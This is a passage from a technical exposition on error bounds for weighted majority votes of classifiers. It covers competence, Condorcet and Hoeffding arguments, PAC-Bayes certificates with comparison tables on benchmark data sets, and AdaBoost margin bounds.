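This holds for any number of labels. Theisen and colleagues prove the left-hand inequality to show that voting cannot help much when the voters rarely disagree. The right-hand inequality shows that voting cannot do much harm in that case either. If voters err on 10% of inputs and disagree on 2%, their vote errs on between 8% and 12%.

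With two labels and d ≤ a, a + d is also the best upper limit obtainable from these two numbers. The vote reaches it when half the weight is wrong on a fraction 2d of the inputs and all the weight is wrong on a further fraction a − d. The average error is then d + (a − d) = a, the disagreement is d, and the vote errs or ties on a fraction 2d + (a − d) = a + d.

The table compares the bounds in three cases. In the first, a very large number of voters err independently, each on 30% of inputs. In the last, three voters' errors are arranged in the worst way that Bax found.

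| Voters | Average error | Disagreement | Factor two | Second-order | C-bound | Average plus disagreement | Vote's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent | 30% | 42% | 60% | 36% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Identical | 10% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 36% | 10% | 10% |
| Bax's three voters | 10% | 6.7% | 20% | 26.7% | 26.2% | 16.7% | 15% |

With many independent voters, W(x) is very close to 0.3 on almost every input, so its variance and the C-bound are both almost zero. The second-order bound stays at or above 36% however many voters are added. With identical voters that err on 10% of inputs, W(x) is either 0 or 1. Its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the C-bound is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16) = 36%. The factor-of-two bound, which uses only the voters' accuracy, is better here at 20%, and knowing also that the voters never disagree gives the exact error of 10%.

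### Competent votes

All of these bounds allow for votes with many narrow wrong majorities and no narrow right ones. Theisen and colleagues exclude such votes by assumption. They call a vote competent if, for every t from 0 to 1/2,

P[t ≤ W(x) < 1/2] ≥ P[1/2 ≤ W(x) ≤ 1 − t]

At t = 0.4, for example, inputs where between 40% and 50% of the weight is wrong must be at least as common as inputs where between 50% and 60% is wrong. At t = 1/2 the left side is zero, so a competent vote ties with probability zero.

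Competence brings the limit on the vote's error down from twice the average error to the average error itself. The proof of Theisen and colleagues amounts to pairing inputs. Because the condition holds at every t, we can pair each input where the vote is wrong with a different input where it is right by an equal or narrower majority. If the wrong weight is w on the first input, it is at least 1 − w on the second. The two wrong weights add up to at least 1, and the vote makes exactly one mistake on the pair. Inputs left without a partner add wrong weight but no mistakes of the vote. Averaging over all inputs gives

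L(MV) ≤ average error

The same pairing works with squares. In each pair the squared wrong weights add up to at least w² + (1 − w)², which is never below 1/2. So the vote's error is at most twice the joint error, and with two labels

L(MV) ≤ 2 · average error − disagreement

Assuming competence thus halves both the factor-two bound and the second-order bound. The halved second-order bound, which uses the disagreement, is the lower of the two when the voters disagree more often than they err. For the many independent voters in the table, it falls from 36% to 18%, still far above the true error of 0%. For the identical voters, the halved factor-two bound is the average error, 10%, which is also the vote's true error.

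With more than two labels, twice the joint error is still a valid bound, but the disagreement is less informative because two wrong voters can disagree with each other. Theisen and colleagues prove that with K labels

L(MV) ≤ (4(K − 1)/K) · (average error − ½ · disagreement)

With ten labels, this bound is 3.6 times the average error minus 1.8 times the disagreement. It is smaller than the average error only when the disagreement is more than 1.44 times the average error.

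Bax's three voters do not form a competent vote. They have W(x) = 2/3 on 15% of inputs, and no inputs have a narrow correct majority to balance those. Even accurate voters can form a vote that isn't competent. In an example from Theisen and colleagues, slightly less than half of the voters are perfect and the rest all fail on the same few inputs. If these are 2% of inputs, the average error is just over 1% and the vote's error is 2%.

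A competent vote does at least as well as its average member, but a vote can also do so without being competent. Suppose that 10% of the voting weight is wrong on each of 90% of the inputs, and 60% is wrong on each of the rest. This vote is not competent, but it errs on 10% of inputs, while its members err on 15% on average. Theisen and colleagues found competence in most of the trained ensembles they tested.

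### A target drawn from the same distribution as the voters

Bayesian learning gives a reason to expect competence. *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) assumes that the correct labels come from a target classifier drawn from a known prior distribution. The learner sees the target's labels on some inputs and discards every hypothesis that contradicts them. The remaining hypotheses keep their prior weights, rescaled to sum to one. Given everything the learner has seen, the target has the same distribution as a voter drawn by weight.

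Take a new input with two possible labels, and let m be the weight on the less popular one. The target itself gives this label with probability m, so the vote errs with probability m. A randomly drawn voter errs when it and the target give different labels, which has probability 2m(1 − m). Since m is at most 1/2, the factor 1 − m lies between 1/2 and 1, and

m ≤ 2m(1 − m) ≤ 2m

Averaging over inputs and targets gives

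L(MV) ≤ average error ≤ 2 · L(MV)

The factor of two now works in the opposite direction, so a random voter errs at most twice as often as the vote. The vote chooses the more probable label on each input, so no method can do better here. A single random hypothesis that fits the data therefore errs at most twice as often as the best possible predictor. Patterson (2001) calls this a "surprising fact" in the lecture notes *Gibbs Classifier*. The bound is useful when there are too many hypotheses to take a vote. The ratio of a random voter's error to the vote's is close to two when the vote is clear (m = 1% gives a random voter an error of 1.98%) and falls to one when the weight is evenly split.

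In the exam example, suppose the true cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 55 and 62. The vote's threshold of 58.5 is then off by 1.75 points on average, and a random consistent threshold is off by 2.33 points.

Choosing the single most probable hypothesis has no such guarantee. Suppose one hypothesis has 10% of the weight and ninety others have 1% each, and that on some input all ninety give the opposite label to the first. The most probable hypothesis then errs on that input with probability 90%, a random one with probability 18%, and the vote with probability 10%. Haussler and colleagues note one drawback of the vote, that it may not belong to the class of hypotheses from which the target came.

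The assumption also makes the disagreement d equal to the average error a, because a random voter and the target are two draws from the same distribution, just as two random voters are. With d = a, the second-order bound and the C-bound are no better than the factor-of-two bound, 2a. But a minority with 40% of the weight is right only 40% of the time, so narrow wrong majorities are less common than equally narrow right ones. The competence bound 2a − d therefore applies, and it equals a, half the value of the other bounds.

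These results hold on average over targets. The vote can still do very badly on a particular target that disagrees with most of the prior weight. The guarantee also depends on the prior being correct. Haussler and colleagues extend their bounds on the total number of mistakes to targets drawn from a distribution other than the prior, adding a penalty that grows with the distance between the two distributions.

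### Independent mistakes

In Condorcet's theorem, an odd number n of voters choose between two labels by simple majority, and each is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above 1/2, the majority's error decreases as n grows and tends to zero.

Suppose that an odd number n of voters err independently and that each is right with probability p. Two more voters can change the outcome only when the majority among the first n rests on a single vote. If the first n − 1 voters are evenly split, the last one decides, and the two new voters correct a wrong decision with probability (1 − p) · p² and spoil a right one with probability p · (1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever p > 1/2, so each added pair makes the majority more accurate. Voters that each err 30% of the time produce a majority that errs 21.6% of the time with three voters, 16.3% with five,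 7.8% with eleven and 2.6% with twenty-one. If p is below 1/2, each added pair makes the majority worse.

Hoeffding's inequality shows how fast the error falls. The proof uses Markov's inequality once more, this time on an exponential of the number of wrong voters, nW(x). For any s > 0,

L(MV) ≤ E[exp(s · nW(x))] / exp(sn/2)

Independence turns the expectation into a product with one factor for each voter. Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor to exp(sa + s²/8), where a is the voter's error rate. The best choice, s = 4(1/2 − a), gives

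L(MV) ≤ exp(−2n(1/2 − a)²)

For 100 voters with 30% error rates, this is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. The exact figure is about 0.002%.

The C-bound for the same 100 voters is 5%. Germain and colleagues prove that this bound falls roughly as 1/n when voters are independent, but their proof requires only that each pair of voters make uncorrelated mistakes. That weaker assumption cannot give an exponential rate. Suppose that on one input in 22, a randomly chosen set of 51 of the 100 voters is wrong, and on every other input a randomly chosen set of 29 is wrong. Each voter still errs on 30% of inputs, and any two voters err together on exactly 9%, as if they were independent. But the vote is wrong on one input in 22, or about 4.5%. Confirming that every pair of voters is uncorrelated therefore does not justify using Hoeffding's bound.

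### Voters of unequal skill

When independent voters differ in skill, giving them equal weights can make the vote less accurate than its best member. Suppose one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority errs 20.8% of the time, about twice as often as the best voter alone.

If the two labels are equally likely beforehand, we can derive the best weights from the odds. A vote for "pass" by a voter who is right with probability p multiplies the odds of a pass by p/(1 − p), and a vote for "fail" divides them by the same number. Independent votes multiply the odds one after another, so their logarithms add up. The best rule is therefore a weighted vote with weights

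w = ln(p/(1 − p))

The 90% voter has a weight of 2.20 and each 60% voter has a weight of 0.41, so the 90% voter always overrules the other two and the error of the vote is 10%. Six 60% voters would have to agree to outvote the 90% voter. A voter who is right half the time has zero weight, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their votes count for the opposite side.

Berend and Kontorovich, in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and analyse how often it errs. The answer depends on what they call the committee potential,

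Φ = Σ (p − 1/2) · ln(p/(1 − p))

where the sum runs over the voters. They prove that

3 / (8 · (1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ))) ≤ L(MV) ≤ exp(−Φ/2)

The error is therefore small exactly when the potential is large, whether the potential comes from a few excellent voters or many mediocre ones. The upper bound is too loose to be useful for small groups, giving 62% for the three voters above. For 100 voters who are right 70% of the time, it gives 0.02%, slightly lower than Hoeffding's bound.

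The proof takes the same exponential step as Hoeffding's but replaces Hoeffding's lemma with a sharper inequality due to Kearns and Saul. The bound in Hoeffding's lemma depends on a voter's weight but not on how rarely the voter errs. If one voter is almost perfect and has nearly all of the weight, Hoeffding's bound on the vote's error stays near 61%, while the true error is close to zero.

In practice the skills are unknown, and plugging in estimates can go wrong. A voter who was right in all of ten trials would get an infinite weight. If each skill comes from a known Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for an unknown probability, the best weight for a voter who was right k times in m trials is

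ln((α + k) / (β + m − k))

where α and β are the parameters of that distribution. With α = β = 1, every skill is equally likely beforehand. Ten successes in ten trials then earn a weight of 2.4, and one success in one trial 0.69. Berend and Kontorovich prove that this rule is optimal under its assumptions but leave it as an open problem to bound its error.

### Separate training does not make mistakes independent

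Berend and Kontorovich describe independence as the only truly restrictive assumption in their setting, since anyone can easily estimate how common each label is. It may seem that we could secure independence by training every voter on its own fresh sample. On any fixed input, this works. Each voter is wrong there with some probability w(x), independently of the others. But w(x) differs between inputs because some inputs are harder than others. For a random input, the chance that two voters are both wrong is

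E[w(x)²] = a² + variance of w(x)

The probability that two voters are both wrong is greater than a², the value for independent mistakes, unless every input is equally hard. If one voter is wrong, the input is more likely to be hard, so the next voter is more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose that each voter is wrong with probability 90% on a quarter of inputs and 10% on the rest, and that voters err independently on any given input. The average error is 30%, as in the example with 100 independent voters, but two voters err together on 21% of inputs instead of 9%. Condorcet's theorem applies to each input separately. As the number of voters grows, the vote becomes almost certain to be right on the easy inputs and wrong on the hard ones, so its error tends to 25%. Three voters already bring it down to 26.4%, so adding more helps little. Applying Hoeffding's bound to 100 of these voters, as if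 their mistakes were independent across all inputs, would give 0.03%.

The bounds that allow for dependence still hold in this example, but they are far above the vote's actual error. With very many voters, the factor of two gives 60%, the C-bound 75% and the second-order bound 84%. The average error plus the disagreement gives a limit of 48%. Because the vote is competent, the limit falls to the average error, 30%.

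Breiman proves the corresponding result for random forests, where the trees share a data set but each grows with its own independent randomness. As the number of trees increases, the forest's error converges to the probability of drawing an input on which a randomly grown tree is more likely to predict one particular wrong label than the correct one. Adding trees therefore does not make a forest overfit, and the error stops falling once there are enough trees to settle the vote on nearly every input.

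## Guarantees for a vote computed from a sample

The bounds so far depend on error rates over the data distribution D, which the learner doesn't know. The learner can only count how often each voter errs on a sample, and a good record may be luck. If a thousand voters guess at random on twenty yes-or-no questions, the best of them will probably get at least 17 right, and a learner who gives that voter most of the weight gains nothing. A guarantee computed from a sample therefore needs an allowance for luck, and this allowance must grow with the sample's influence on the weights.

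### Prior weights, posterior weights and the allowance for luck

PAC-Bayesian theory measures this influence by comparing two sets of weights. The learner fixes the prior weights π(h) before seeing the sample and chooses the posterior weights ρ(h) afterwards, by any method. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Seldin stresses that the prior need not describe anything real. The guarantee still holds with a poor prior, but it is looser.

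The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the posterior weights have moved from the prior ones:

KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h) · ln(ρ(h)/π(h))

The KL divergence is zero if the final weights are the same as the starting weights. If the learner starts with equal weights on N voters and ends with equal weights on k of them, the divergence is ln(N/k). Dropping half of the voters gives 0.69, putting all the weight on one voter out of 100 gives 4.6, and putting it all on one out of 22,000 gives 10.

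A related divergence compares two error rates, q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If a classifier's true error rate is p, the chance that its error rate on n examples is q or lower, for q < p, is at most exp(−n · kl(q‖p)). A large kl(q‖p) therefore means that such a low observed error rate would be very unlikely.

Now let q be the average error on the sample and p the average error on D. The PAC-Bayes theorem, in the form due to Matthias Seeger (2002) and Andreas Maurer (2004), states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, all posterior weights satisfy

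kl(q‖p) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, KL is 10, the voters err on 5% of the sample on average, and we want 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. The logarithm is ln(4,000) ≈ 8.3, and the right-hand side is 18.3/10,000 = 0.00183. The largest p with kl(5%‖p) ≤ 0.00183 is about 6.4%, which is our upper limit on the average error. Doubling the unrounded value limits the vote's error to 12.9%. This kind of computed limit is often called a certificate.

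Most of this certificate comes from the doubling, because the allowance for luck adds only 1.4 percentage points to the average error. About 0.9 of those points would remain even if the weights had not moved. The allowance is smaller when the voters make few mistakes. If every voter with nonzero weight classifies all 10,000 examples correctly, then q = 0 and the limit on the average error is 0.18%. Masegosa and colleagues note that, in general, the allowance shrinks like 1/√n when the sample error is large and like 1/n when it is close to zero.

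### Why the theorem covers all weightings at once

The learner picks ρ after seeing the sample, from infinitely many possibilities, so a guarantee for one fixed ρ would be of no use. The proof avoids this problem with an inequality that holds for any function φ and any weights ρ:

Σ ρ(h)φ(h) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln Σ π(h) · exp(φ(h))

It follows from the concavity of the logarithm. Let φ(h) be n times the kl between h's error rate on the sample and its true error rate. The last sum, Z, then depends on the prior and the sample but not on ρ.

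For any voter fixed in advance, Maurer showed that exp(φ(h)) has a mean of at most 2√n over random samples. The prior weights are also fixed in advance, so Z has a mean of at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, Z exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds simultaneously for every ρ with ln(2√n/δ) as its last term. Because kl is convex, the kl between the two average error rates is at most the average of the voters' kl values, and dividing by n gives the theorem.

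Seldin compares guarantees based on the VC dimension to an all-you-can-eat buffet, where customers pay the same price whatever they eat. In a PAC-Bayes guarantee, the complexity penalty depends on how far the learner moves the weights from the prior.

The proof requires that the voters not depend on the sample used to measure their errors. This is a problem for random forests, whose trees are grown from the data. Each tree trains on a random resample, which misses any given example with probability about 37%. Masegosa and colleagues solve the problem by testing each tree on the examples it missed and replacing n with the smallest number of examples that any tree missed. Another solution is to split the sample in half, grow some trees on each half, and test them on the other half.

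### Training on the doubled bound

Since the theorem holds for all weightings, a learning algorithm can search for the weights that minimize its own error guarantee. An algorithm that does this is called self-bounding.

Minimizing the doubled bound can make the vote much worse. The average error is lowest when the single best voter has all the weight, and only the KL term penalizes concentrating the weight this way. Suppose that 100 voters err independently, 99 of them on 30% of inputs and one on 28%, and that their error rates on 10,000 examples match these figures. With equal weights, the bound is 63.7%, although the vote almost never errs. Moving all the weight to the best voter lowers the bound to 60.6% but raises the vote's error to 28%.

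The concentration can be extreme even when the voters are almost equally good. Masegosa and colleagues train with a slightly looser version of the theorem that is easier to minimize:

p ≤ q/(1 − λ/2) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (λ(1 − λ/2)n)

This bound holds for all λ between 0 and 2 at once. For a given λ, the best weights are proportional to π(h) · exp(−λ · mistakes of h on the sample). In the example with 5% errors and a KL of 10, the best λ is about 0.24. At that value, a voter that makes 20 more mistakes than another on 10,000 examples gets less than 1% of the other's weight.

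Masegosa and colleagues saw the same effect in random forests of 100 trees, trained on data sets with 3,000 to 70,000 examples. Minimizing the doubled bound put all the weight on a few top trees. The certificate improved, but on every data set the vote made considerably more errors on new data than a vote with equal weights.

### Estimating how often voters err together

One remedy is to minimize a bound that includes the joint error. Masegosa and colleagues apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to pairs of voters and multiply the resulting limit on the joint error by four. The KL term doubles to 2 · KL(ρ‖π) because the distributions are now over pairs. With the same 10,000 examples and a KL(ρ‖π) of 10, a joint error of 1% on the sample gives a certificate of 7.8%, well below 12.9%. A joint error of 3% gives 17.9%.

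In forests, there is also less data for measuring joint errors. Only about 14% of the examples are left out of the training samples of both trees in a typical pair, so a sample of 10,000 leaves about 1,350 for testing the pair. When there are only two possible labels, unlabelled inputs can be used to estimate the disagreement. But the disagreement is large when voting works well, and large rates take more data to estimate. Masegosa and colleagues' rule of thumb is that using unlabelled inputs helps only when their number exceeds the square of the number of labelled examples, so a thousand labelled examples would require more than a million unlabelled inputs.

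For forests with equal weights, the doubled bound was usually the lowest of those compared, and the joint-error bound was lowest on only 5 of 16 data sets. The joint-error bound did better as a training objective. Minimizing it spread the weight over many trees, generally did not harm accuracy on new data, and sometimes improved it.

John Shawe-Taylor and David Hardoon (2009) and Lacasse and colleagues (2010) developed a binomial bound that uses larger groups of voters. When the vote is wrong on an example, there is at least a one-half probability that at least half of N randomly drawn voters are also wrong. The vote's error is therefore at most twice the chance that at least half of N random voters err. As N grows, that chance approaches the vote's error, but the KL term is multiplied by N. With N = 100, a KL of 10 and 10,000 examples, the bound on the vote's error would be 19% even if no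 group of 100 had half or more of its voters wrong on any example in the sample.

Wu and colleagues (2021) avoid the unknown quantities in the C-bound's denominator with their adjustable level μ. For a fixed μ, the denominator (1/2 − μ)² is known, so only the numerator needs estimating.

Minimizing the C-bound was difficult for years. Germain and colleagues could do it only when every voter was paired with one that always gives the opposite label, and their method could shift weight only within pairs. In 2021, Viallard and colleagues published algorithms that directly minimize a PAC-Bayesian C-bound. On all seven two-label data sets in the experiments described below, one of these algorithms gave a higher certificate than the factor-of-two bound.

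### Drawing whole votes at random

Zantedeschi and colleagues (2021) avoided these indirect bounds by randomizing over whole votes instead of single voters. Each list of weights defines one vote. If the learner draws the list from a posterior distribution Q, with a prior distribution P fixed in advance, the PAC-Bayes theorem applies to the votes themselves. The theorem then bounds the average error of the randomly drawn votes without a factor of two.

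Here Q is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of positive weights that add up to one. It has one positive parameter per voter, and a voter's mean weight is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. With two labels, the probability that a random vote errs on a given input has an exact formula, which uses only the total parameter of the voters that are right and the total of those that are wrong. If these totals are 7 and 3, a random vote errs with probability 9%, compared with 30% for a random voter. If they are 70 and 30, the probability for a random vote is below 0.01%. Larger parameters make the random vote behave more like a fixed one, but they usually increase the KL.

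The guarantee covers only the random procedure, so every prediction needs a fresh draw of the weights. In September 2026, Bastian and colleagues removed this requirement. Their learner draws one list of weights w from Q after training and keeps it. If q is this vote's error on the sample and p its true error, then with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

kl(q‖p) ≤ (ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

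Here Q(w) and P(w) are the densities of Q and P at the drawn weights w. The mean of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over draws from Q is KL(Q‖P), so the bound for one fixed vote is typically about as tight as the bound for the random procedure, though an unlucky draw can make it looser. A second version of the bound replaces this term with a Rényi divergence, which doesn't depend on the draw because it compares the whole distributions. This version is more stable to optimize but gives looser bounds.

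The guarantee covers only one draw from one training procedure fixed in advance, whereas the original theorem covers all distributions Q at once. A learner who draws k votes and keeps the best must use δ/k in place of δ. When the voters come from the data, the learner draws one vote for each half of the sample. The certificate then bounds the average of the two votes' error rates, so either vote alone could have an error rate up to twice the bound.

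### An exact relation between the vote and its members

Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, replace the factor of two with an equation. Let o be the mean wrong weight on inputs that the vote gets right, and i the mean wrong weight on inputs that it gets wrong. The average error is the mean wrong weight over all inputs, so

average error = i · L(MV) + o · (1 − L(MV))

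Solving for the vote's error gives

L(MV) = (average error − o) / (i − o)

Suppose the average error is 10%, and that an average of 4% of the weight is on wrong hypotheses when the vote is right and 70% when the vote is wrong. The vote's error is then (10% − 4%)/(70% − 4%) ≈ 9.1%, less than half the upper bound of 20% obtained by doubling the average error.

The factor of two is the worst case of this equation. The vote errs only where at least half the weight is wrong, so i is at least 1/2, and o cannot be negative. With the average error fixed, raising o or i can only lower the right-hand side, so it is largest at o = 0 and i = 1/2, where it equals twice the average error.

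The equation also accounts for the examples in earlier sections:

| Voters | Average error | o | i | Vote's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, independent mistakes | 10% | 8.3% | 67.9% | 2.8% |
| Identical | 10% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Bax's three voters | 10% | 0% | 66.7% | 15% |
| Very many, with a quarter of inputs hard | 30% | 10% | 90% | 25% |

Rearranging the equation shows when voting helps:

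average error − L(MV) = o · (1 − L(MV)) − (1 − i) · L(MV)

The first term on the right is the weight of wrong members that the vote overrules, and the second is the weight of right members that it overrules. In the example with 4% and 70%, these are 3.6% and 2.7% of all weight, so the vote's error rate is 0.9 percentage points lower than that of its average member.

A certificate requires lower bounds on o and i, which are unknown, like the vote's error. Leblanc and Germain prove a PAC-Bayes theorem for estimating them from the sample, but it holds only for a vote chosen before seeing that sample. For such a vote, it is simpler to count its mistakes directly. When the weights are learned from the sample, they use bounds that hold with certainty for any data.

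With ordinary voter weights, the limit on o is usually zero. The limit on i is the weight of the lightest majority, which is the smallest total weight of at least one half that any group of voters can have. If three voters have weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, the lightest majority has 60%, so the vote's error is at most 1/0.6 = 1.67 times the average error. Finding the lightest majority means splitting the weights into two groups as equal as possible. This partition problem is hard in theory, but solving it took about a tenth of a second or less in these experiments.

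This partition bound helps most when a few voters have most of the weight. A hundred voters with equal weight can split exactly in half, so the factor is two again. If one voter has 95% of the weight, the factor falls to 1/0.95, or about 1.05, but the vote then always matches that voter's prediction.

### Certificates on real data

Leblanc and Germain tested the partition bound on twelve data sets. For the seven with two labels, the voters were decision stumps, each of which compares one feature with a threshold, and there were ten thresholds per feature. For the other five, the voters were the 200 trees of a random forest, with 100 grown on each half of the sample. The partition method minimized the PAC-Bayes bound on the average error and then adjusted the weights. Every other method minimized its own certificate. The table gives certificates, followed by error rates on separate test data.

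| Data set | Factor two | Second-order | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms (edible or not) | 12.2% / 4.8% | 20.6% / 0.5% | 6.1% / 4.8% |
| Phishing (fake websites) | 25.8% / 11.1% | 33.6% / 6.4% | 24.9% / 11.1% |
| CodRNA (type of RNA) | 40.2% / 12.0% | 47.4% / 11.7% | 24.7% / 23.6% |
| Adult (income over $50,000) | 46.9% / 22.2% | 52.9% / 15.8% | 23.2% / 21.7% |
| Pendigits (handwritten digits) | 12.0% / 2.5% | 17.1% / 1.5% | 8.9% / 1.4% |
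| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 26.9% / 8.0% | 44.7% / 4.4% | 23.6% / 22.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 40.7% / 17.1% | 58.6% / 13.0% | 26.6% / 25.4% |

The partition certificate was the lowest on all twelve data sets, and often about half the factor-two certificate. But much of this gain seems to come from concentrating the weight until there is hardly a vote. On Mushrooms, the partition certificate is exactly half the factor-two certificate and the test error is the same, as one would expect if a single stump held all the weight. The factor of two would then be unnecessary, because the vote would simply be that stump's prediction. On MNIST, choosing the classifier with the lower certificate would lead to about five times as many test errors. The partition method gives a certificate of 23.6% for a classifier that errs on 22.6% of test images, while the second-order method gives 44.7% for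 one that errs on 4.4%.

Leblanc and Germain acknowledge this trade-off. They also tried the partition bound with Dirichlet distributions, which on MNIST gave a test error of 4.3% but a certificate of 31.3%. Their largest improvement was from 16.8% to 1.4% on Sensorless, a data set of motor conditions. This is probably largely due to a poorly optimized baseline, since Bastian and colleagues obtained a factor-two certificate of 2.2% on the same data.

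Bastian and colleagues used similar stumps and forests on fifteen data sets of 306 to 70,000 examples each. The next table shows their results for the same seven data sets, again with the certificate before the test error. The last column uses their tighter bound, which includes the density ratio.

| Data set | Factor two | Random vote (Dirichlet) | One drawn vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 12.3% / 4.6% | 4.7% / 1.3% | 6.0% / 1.9% |
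| Phishing | 25.7% / 11.3% | 13.6% / 8.2% | 15.3% / 7.9% |
| CodRNA | 49.5% / 23.5% | 15.9% / 12.8% | 18.2% / 14.7% |
| Adult | 46.9% / 22.1% | 24.8% / 22.3% | 26.8% / 24.1% |
| Pendigits | 21.7% / 8.3% | 4.8% / 3.4% | 5.1% / 3.4% |
| MNIST | 47.2% / 22.4% | 15.9% / 14.9% | 16.0% / 14.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.2% / 25.3% | 22.6% / 21.4% | 22.6% / 21.4% |

Across the fifteen data sets, the certificate for one drawn vote was 1.3 to 4.3 times lower than the factor-two certificate, and the test error was also lower on ten of them. Compared with redrawing the vote for every prediction, fixing it raised the certificate by at most 0.3 percentage points on the six data sets with more than two labels. The largest increase overall, from 42.2% to 51.5%, was on Haberman, the smallest data set. Training was also usually faster, taking 39 minutes instead of 84 on MNIST, but it was slower on three of the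 smaller data sets.

The drawn vote was somewhat less accurate than votes trained on other objectives. On Splice, a data set of DNA sequences, it erred on 10.1% of test cases, while a vote trained on the binomial bound erred on 7.1%. On Adult, the drawn vote had a test error of 24.07% in all ten runs. About 24% of the people in that data set earn more than $50,000, so these votes probably predicted that nobody did. The vote trained on the binomial bound erred on 16.2% of people, but its certificate was 41.0%.

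The forest results in the two tables are hard to compare. On MNIST, the second-order certificates are nearly equal, 44.7% in Leblanc and Germain's experiments and 44.8% in Bastian and colleagues', but the test errors are 4.4% and 14.3%. The factor-two columns differ partly because Leblanc and Germain also allowed Gaussian noise around a list of weights. On MNIST, this means doubling the error of noisy votes instead of single trees.

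A learner with plenty of labelled data can more simply set some aside and count the finished vote's mistakes on them. If a vote errs on 4.4% of 14,000 held-out images, an exact binomial calculation limits its true error to about 4.7% with 95% confidence. This is far below every MNIST certificate in the tables. The advantage disappears when data are scarce. The Haberman data set has records of only 306 patients, and 16 mistakes on 61 held-out patients give a limit of about 37%. Leblanc and Germain's partition certificate for Haberman is 37.8%, and it requires no held-out patients.

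## Clear majorities on the training data and error on new data

When the members of a vote are barely better than guessing, doubling their average error gives no useful bound on the vote's error. Margin bounds can still give one because they take into account the size of the majorities. They bound the vote's error on new data by the share of training examples on which the majority is narrow, plus a term for the complexity of the members.

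### Boosting and the puzzle it posed

Boosting builds accurate votes out of weak voters. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire derived from their gambler's weight update, keeps a weight on every training example and starts with equal ones. On each round a base learner returns a voter with weighted error ε below one half, and AdaBoost gives that voter the weight

α = ½ · ln((1 − ε)/ε)

This is half the log-odds weight that is optimal for independent voters. AdaBoost then multiplies the weights of the examples the voter misclassified by e^α, multiplies the others by e^(−α), and rescales. If ε is 20%, the weights of the misclassified examples double and the others halve before rescaling. The two groups then have equal total weight, so this voter would do no better than guessing on the reweighted examples, and the next voter has to be different.

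*Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) shows the effect on an artificial problem with seven features, each of which independently matches the label 90% of the time. The base learner returns the single feature that best predicts the label. A majority vote of all seven features errs on 0.3% of inputs. With 500 training examples, bagging kept picking the few features that happened to predict the label best in the sample, and its vote erred on 5.6% of inputs, compared with 0.6% for AdaBoost's vote.

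On a real letter-recognition dataset, a single decision tree had a test error of 13.8%. AdaBoost's vote over five trees made no mistakes on the training data and had a test error of 8.4%. More trees could not lower the training error, but with 1,000 trees, containing more than two million nodes in total, the test error fell to 3.1%. One would have expected overfitting, because an earlier bound by Freund and Schapire grows with the number of rounds.

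Schapire and colleagues attributed this to the margins, which kept changing after the training error reached zero. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5. After a hundred rounds none did, and on every example the correct letter's voting weight exceeded that of any other letter by more than half of the total. AdaBoost puts the most weight on the examples with the smallest margins so far, even when the vote already classifies them correctly.

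They also proved that this happens whenever every voter has a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ on its round. For any θ up to γ, the share of training examples with margin θ or less falls exponentially with the number of rounds. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (Høgsgaard, 2026) shows that with n training examples, all margins exceed γ/2 after ln(n)/γ² rounds. With 10,000 examples and voters with a weighted error of 40%, that takes about 920 rounds, and every example then has more than 52.5% of the weight on its correct label.

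### From clear majorities to a bound on error

The proof by Schapire and colleagues replaces the weighted vote with a much simpler one, the small vote, that behaves almost identically. The small vote is formed by drawing N voters from a finite set H, with probability proportional to their weights and repeats allowed, and giving each draw one equal vote.

On an input where the full vote has margin θ, each drawn voter is right with probability (1 + θ)/2, so the small vote's margin is θ on average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it falls to θ/2 or below to

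exp(−Nθ²/8)

For N = 1,000 and θ = 0.2, the bound exp(−Nθ²/8) is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. A margin of 0.2 in the full vote means that voters with 60% of the weight are right, and the small vote's margin falls to 0.1 or below only if 550 or fewer of the 1,000 drawn voters are right. The same bound applies to an input that the full vote gets wrong, where it limits the probability that the small vote has a margin above θ/2.

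If the full vote is wrong on a new input from D, the small vote has a margin above θ/2 there with probability at most exp(−Nθ²/8) over the draw of voters. The full vote's error is therefore at most the small vote's chance of a margin of θ/2 or less, averaged over draws, plus exp(−Nθ²/8).

The next step compares margins on D with margins in the training sample. There are infinitely many ways to weight the voters in H but at most |H|^N small votes, and the margin of each takes only N + 1 values. For one small vote and one margin level, the share of low margins on D exceeds the share in the sample by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Adding these probabilities over all small votes and levels gives a limit on the excess that holds for all of them at once with high probability.

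Finally, the proof returns from the small vote to the full one, this time on the training examples. Where the full vote's margin is above θ, the small vote's margin is θ/2 or less with probability at most exp(−Nθ²/8). Putting the steps together, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(MV) ≤ (share of training examples with margin ≤ θ) + 2·exp(−Nθ²/8) + √(ln(N(N + 1)²·|H|^N/δ) / (2n))

for every vote over H, every θ and every N. A larger N makes the small vote a better copy but increases the number of small votes. Schapire and colleagues set N to (4/θ²) · ln(n/ln|H|), after which the last two terms together are of order

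√( ln n · ln|H| / (θ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n )

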